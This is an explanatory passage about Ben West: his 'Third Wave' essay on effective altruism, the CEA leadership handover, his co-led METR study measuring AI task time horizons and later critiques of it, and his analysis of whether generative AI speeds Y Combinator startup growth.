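In the first wave, from about 2010 to 2017, the movement was short of money and mostly asked well-off people to donate to global health charities. In the second, up to 2023, it was short of skilled people, so it asked students and young professionals to change careers. Its leading cause in those years was longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. West's career roughly follows this pattern, since he was a donor and founder before he became a charity worker. He called the division into waves highly simplified and noted that it omitted animal welfare, the cause that had drawn him to the movement.

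He gave two reasons for thinking a third wave had begun. The movement had much less money, because FTX had collapsed and shares in Meta, the source of the fortune behind Open Philanthropy, had fallen. Worry about AI had also become fairly mainstream. If he had to choose a starting date, he would pick 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

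West then sketched three possible futures, which he did not present as the most likely ones.

| Possible future | What is scarce | What the movement asks of people | Leading cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Politics and civil society:** the public wants heavy regulation of AI, and the technical problems turn out to be fairly easy | Political will | Voting and campaigning | AI regulation |
| **Forefront of weirdness:** AI safety becomes a field of its own, and EA moves on to stranger questions | Research | Research | Whether digital minds can be sentient |
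| **Return to non-AI causes:** AI safety becomes a field of its own, and its supporters leave EA | Money | Donations | Animal welfare |

Commenters questioned both of his reasons. One noted that US shares were within 6% of their record and Meta was 26% below its peak. He estimated that non-FTX funding was about the same as before, and greater than during most of the second wave. West's colleague Lizka Vaintrob was unsure that public concern about AI would last, since events that dominate the news for a few weeks often change little.

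Another reader thought the new wave began with the FTX collapse and that the most important change was the damage to EA's reputation. West cited survey work he had done with a coauthor, which found that the collapse had little effect on EA's public image. The objection then became that most people had never heard of EA, so their opinion of it would matter only when a wealthy opponent, such as a large AI company, had a reason to tell them about Bankman-Fried.

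### The handover to Zach Robinson

The three-person search committee for a permanent head, which included Dalton, considered hundreds of candidates and used dozens of blind-graded work tests. On 28 December 2023 the boards announced that they had chosen Zach Robinson, who was then running the American half of Effective Ventures and took no part in the decision. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Zachary Robinson will be CEA's next CEO*, Robinson promised to build on the foundations that Dalton, West and the team had laid.

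West encouraged a colleague to post an assessment of Robinson for people who did not know him. The colleague was favourable about Robinson's management but had two concerns. Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy, which provided most of CEA's funding. The colleague thought this made CEA think less independently and could make it hard to remove Robinson if he proved a bad fit. Robinson was also a trustee of the body that helps oversee the AI company Anthropic, and the colleague worried that people in the movement might find it harder to speak out against it.

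Robinson planned to start in mid-February 2024, a little over ten months after West's appointment was announced in April 2023. That interval was within the range the prediction market had given. West was still interim managing director when he gave *Opening Remarks* (2024), a talk about the state of the movement, at the EA Global conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. By 2025 he was at METR.

### How the "Third Wave" predictions turned out

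West had considered titling the essay "EA in a World Where People Actually Listen to Us". He returned to that title after a US congressional commission recommended a national race to build advanced AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had once worked for the FTX Future Fund, had made a similar case in a widely read memo. West admitted he used to think it silly and self-important to worry that forum arguments might start an arms race, because he assumed defence officials would not be listening.

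Commenters disagreed about how much the movement was to blame for this. Some said that most people working on AI safety opposed a race and that the commission had heard only what it wanted to hear. Others replied that some of the movement's policy specialists had favoured beating China. In either case, officials could adopt the claim that AI would be powerful without the warning about losing control of it.

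In a later comment on the essay, West wrote that he had been reasonably correct to treat the open letter as the point where AI safety became mainstream. He thought he had been much less correct about money, because many people who had grown rich from AI were now donating to EA causes. CEA's shortfall shows that money was tight for some organisations in 2023, but West was wrong to expect this to last.

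None of the three futures had quite happened. "Politics and civil society" came closest, since work on AI safety increasingly involved the public. But West did not think that many people wanted heavy regulation, or that the technical problems had proved easy. The other two futures required AI safety to separate from EA, and he did not think that had really happened.

He suggested a new description of EA, as a sign of how committed people are more than of what they believe. Large parts of society now take it for granted that AI is dangerous, he wrote, but very few people change careers or give away much of their income because of it. He expected those who did, including whistleblowers, to be disproportionately people who know what an insecticide-treated bednet is. West gave no figures for this, and someone who has spent years in the movement will naturally know more whistleblowers and donors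 from inside it than from outside. Someone could check the claim by counting how many of the people who take such steps had earlier ties to EA.

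## What did West do at METR, and how has that work held up?

West co-led a 2025 METR study which found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. The doubling has since sped up. The measurements for individual systems are rough, though, and real work is often much harder for AI than the tasks in the study. In 2025 West also considered founding another company and tested whether AI was helping startups grow faster.

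### Dates and role

West probably joined METR between February 2024, when he stopped leading CEA, and March 2025, when METR published the study. In September 2025, an EA Forum reader still thought he worked there. He has since left, but neither METR's staff page nor his forum profile gives a leaving date or new employer, and no later job is public.

West's job title, "technical staff", is vague, so the best evidence of what he did is the study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A note marks Thomas Kwa and West as equal contributors, ahead of 24 other authors. Kwa, West and their colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing the idea of rating AI by human working time.

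### Measuring AI in human working time

Researchers usually compare AI systems by their scores on a set of test problems. Each test soon becomes too easy, and scores on different tests are hard to compare. METR's team instead measured how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a system can do. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

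The team put together 170 tasks that a computer could mark, nearly all in software or machine learning. Each would take a person between a second and 30 hours.

| Time a person needs | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script from a list of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
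| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data between formats, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite part of a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming to make it 30 times faster |

The human times came from more than 800 attempts by professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed. The team used only the successful attempts and took the geometric mean of their times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. For 21 tasks, the team relied on researchers' estimates.

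It then ran 12 leading models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel, so the model's chance of success is σ(0), which is one half.

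OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If o3's 80% horizon was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, β would be about 0.86 with natural logarithms, and o3 would have a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task according to the curve.

These probabilities describe the whole set of tasks and can mislead about any one of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of running results, gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

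The researchers also read a sample of failed attempts to see what had changed between models. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, although the tasks o1 failed were harder.

### The doubling time

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Going from two seconds to 110 minutes takes between 11 and 12 doublings. The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

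A working month is 167 hours, about 91 times o3's horizon. Reaching it would take about 6.5 more doublings, or roughly 3.7 years at 207 days each. Counting from o3's release in April 2025, AI would get there around the end of 2028. The study's own range was mid-2028 to mid-2031. That range probably extends later in part because o3 was already above the long-run trend, so starting from o3 gives an early date.

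There were already signs of faster growth in 2025, since the models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In January 2026 one of the study's main authors wrote in a METR note that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the figure at about 3.6 months. Neither West nor Kwa is among its contributors.

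| Estimate | Doubling time | Time from 110 minutes to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 study, slow end of the interval | 240 days | 4.3 years |
| 2025 study, main result | 207 days | 3.7 years |
| 2025 study, fast end of the interval | 166 days | 3.0 years |
| 2025 study, models from 2024 only | 143 days | 2.5 years |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 2.0 years |

At the 2025 rate, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year. At the newer rate, a doubling every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold. If that rate held steady from April 2025, month-long tasks would come within reach in spring 2027. The study was right that growth was exponential, but its main estimate of the growth rate now looks much too low for tasks of this kind.

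### How precise are the horizons?

Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The January note gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author had "no idea" whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

This is largely because METR has too few long tasks. When it enlarged its task set that month, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the other 26 (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates too. If METR consistently misjudges the length of long tasks, it will also misjudge how much growth has sped up.

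Two outside analyses from autumn 2026 support the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. Individual horizons changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after three hours would need more than three hours to finish the task.

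ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of the newest models most, and the true growth would be faster than it measured.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models' time horizons were in the 2 to 30 minute range. It can't explain the growth since o3, whose time horizon was already well past half an hour.

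### Tidy tasks and real work

A two-hour "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI system works alone, though the name can suggest the latter. AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. When the team compared contractors with METR's own programmers on repairs to METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A task that METR rates at two hours might therefore take someone who knows the code 7 to 24 minutes. A manager deciding whether to give a job to AI should compare the AI with the time the usual employee needs.

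METR's tasks are tidy as well, with clear instructions and an automatic check. The study scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on tidier and messier tasks. That would mean results on tidy tasks overstate what AI can do at a given moment, but not how fast it is improving.

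Even the messier tasks were checked automatically, so this evidence doesn't cover work that only a person can judge. For the November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in choosing a research direction.

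Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections with records of work inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure these longer horizons. Other people extrapolated them from a general index of AI ability.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, real work would be only about 18 months behind, since 33 is about five doublings and each takes 3.6 months. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, real work will fall further behind, and the similar rates in the 2025 study will have been a poor guide.

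### Would AI make a company quicker to sell?

In September 2025, West wrote about founding another company in *Generative AI is not causing YCombinator companies to grow more quickly*, posted under the username Xodarap (2025). Some people had asked him to consider returning to earning to give. He hesitated mainly because startups usually take 6 to 10 years to find a buyer or go public, which is a problem for founders who expect AI to automate all human labour within ten years. A company founded that autumn would pay out between 2031 and 2035, and his own study projected that AI would already be doing month-long software tasks by then.

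Generative AI might shorten the wait. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator (YC), said that its winter 2025 companies were together growing by 10% a week, though he didn't say what was growing. Anything growing at that rate triples in about 12 weeks.

West collected a list of YC companies and had an AI model, Claude Haiku 3.5, search the web for each one's valuation in every year after it left the programme. He adjusted the results for inflation, checked a random sample and verified the top companies by hand. Since he couldn't tell how much each company used generative AI, he compared companies from 2023 onwards, after the launch of ChatGPT, with all earlier ones.

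| | One year after YC | Two years after YC |
|---|---|---|
| Companies from 2023 or later in the top 20 | 1 (Legora) | 1 (Tennr) |
| Their share of all companies with data | 34% | 16% |
| Average valuation, 2023 or later | $7.9m | $13.3m |
| Average valuation, before 2023 | $13.3m | $46.1m |

The two-year list is weaker evidence than it looks. If newer companies appeared in proportion to their numbers, about three would be on it, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 15%. The one-year list would have about seven, and the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 0.3%. Luck is a poor explanation for the one-year result, but higher interest rates or a decline in YC's own appeal could explain it.

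West trusted the averages less than the lists, partly because valuations of small private companies are hard to find. He also thought the average had fallen because YC's batches had grown, from 16 companies in winter 2009 to 159 in summer 2025. Averages still matter to someone who wants to donate the proceeds, and he had based his 2022 estimate of founders' incomes on them.

Timing was a bigger problem. A company with two years of data in September 2025 had left YC by September 2023, when AI was far less useful to programmers. The companies Tan was talking about had left only in 2025, so West had no data on their later growth and could not confirm or refute Tan's claim. He put "yet" in the title because it might be too early to see an effect.

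A LessWrong reader suggested that AI might raise revenue while lowering valuations, because a product that is quick to build is also quick to copy. Figures from the payments company Stripe showed AI companies increasing their revenue unusually fast. West thought Stripe's top companies were probably better than YC's, and that AI companies kept less of each dollar as profit. Data from Carta, which tracks startups' finances, seemed to support him at first, since companies were taking longer to raise their first money. By March 2026, Carta's *Startups Grow Faster With Fewer Employees Than Ever* (Walker, 2026) reported that AI startups were growing revenue at record speed. But they were spending as much as ever, with AI costs replacing wages, so the record revenue need not mean a higher sale price.

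West concluded that founders should expect to do about as well as YC's software companies always had. He could think of few companies that had sold for more than $1 billion within four years of starting, but he hadn't checked whether such sales used to be rarer.

### The 2026 follow-up

West returned to the question in 2026 with a post that originally said AI had not made companies grow faster. When a reader questioned the title, West planned to reply that the data showed no statistically significant difference, but he first asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to confirm this. None of the measures in the post showed a significant difference. But after Opus adjusted for the companies' ages, those from after ChatGPT's launch were worth 1.5 times as much on a logarithmic scale, with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that a gap that large would appear about once in a thousand tries if there were no real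 difference. West changed the title to say that the companies "still aren't growing much faster".

The correction is fair, and "much" is a reasonable word for the result. A logarithmic scale gives less weight to the few huge companies that dominate the average, so the typical company may have improved without any change in what founders earn on average. The comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from that of everything else that changed after 2022. The gain is small for a founder worried about the wait. If a company's value grows by 50% a year, being worth 1.5 times as much puts it one year ahead in a process that usually takes 6 to 10 years. West has not publicly announced a new company.
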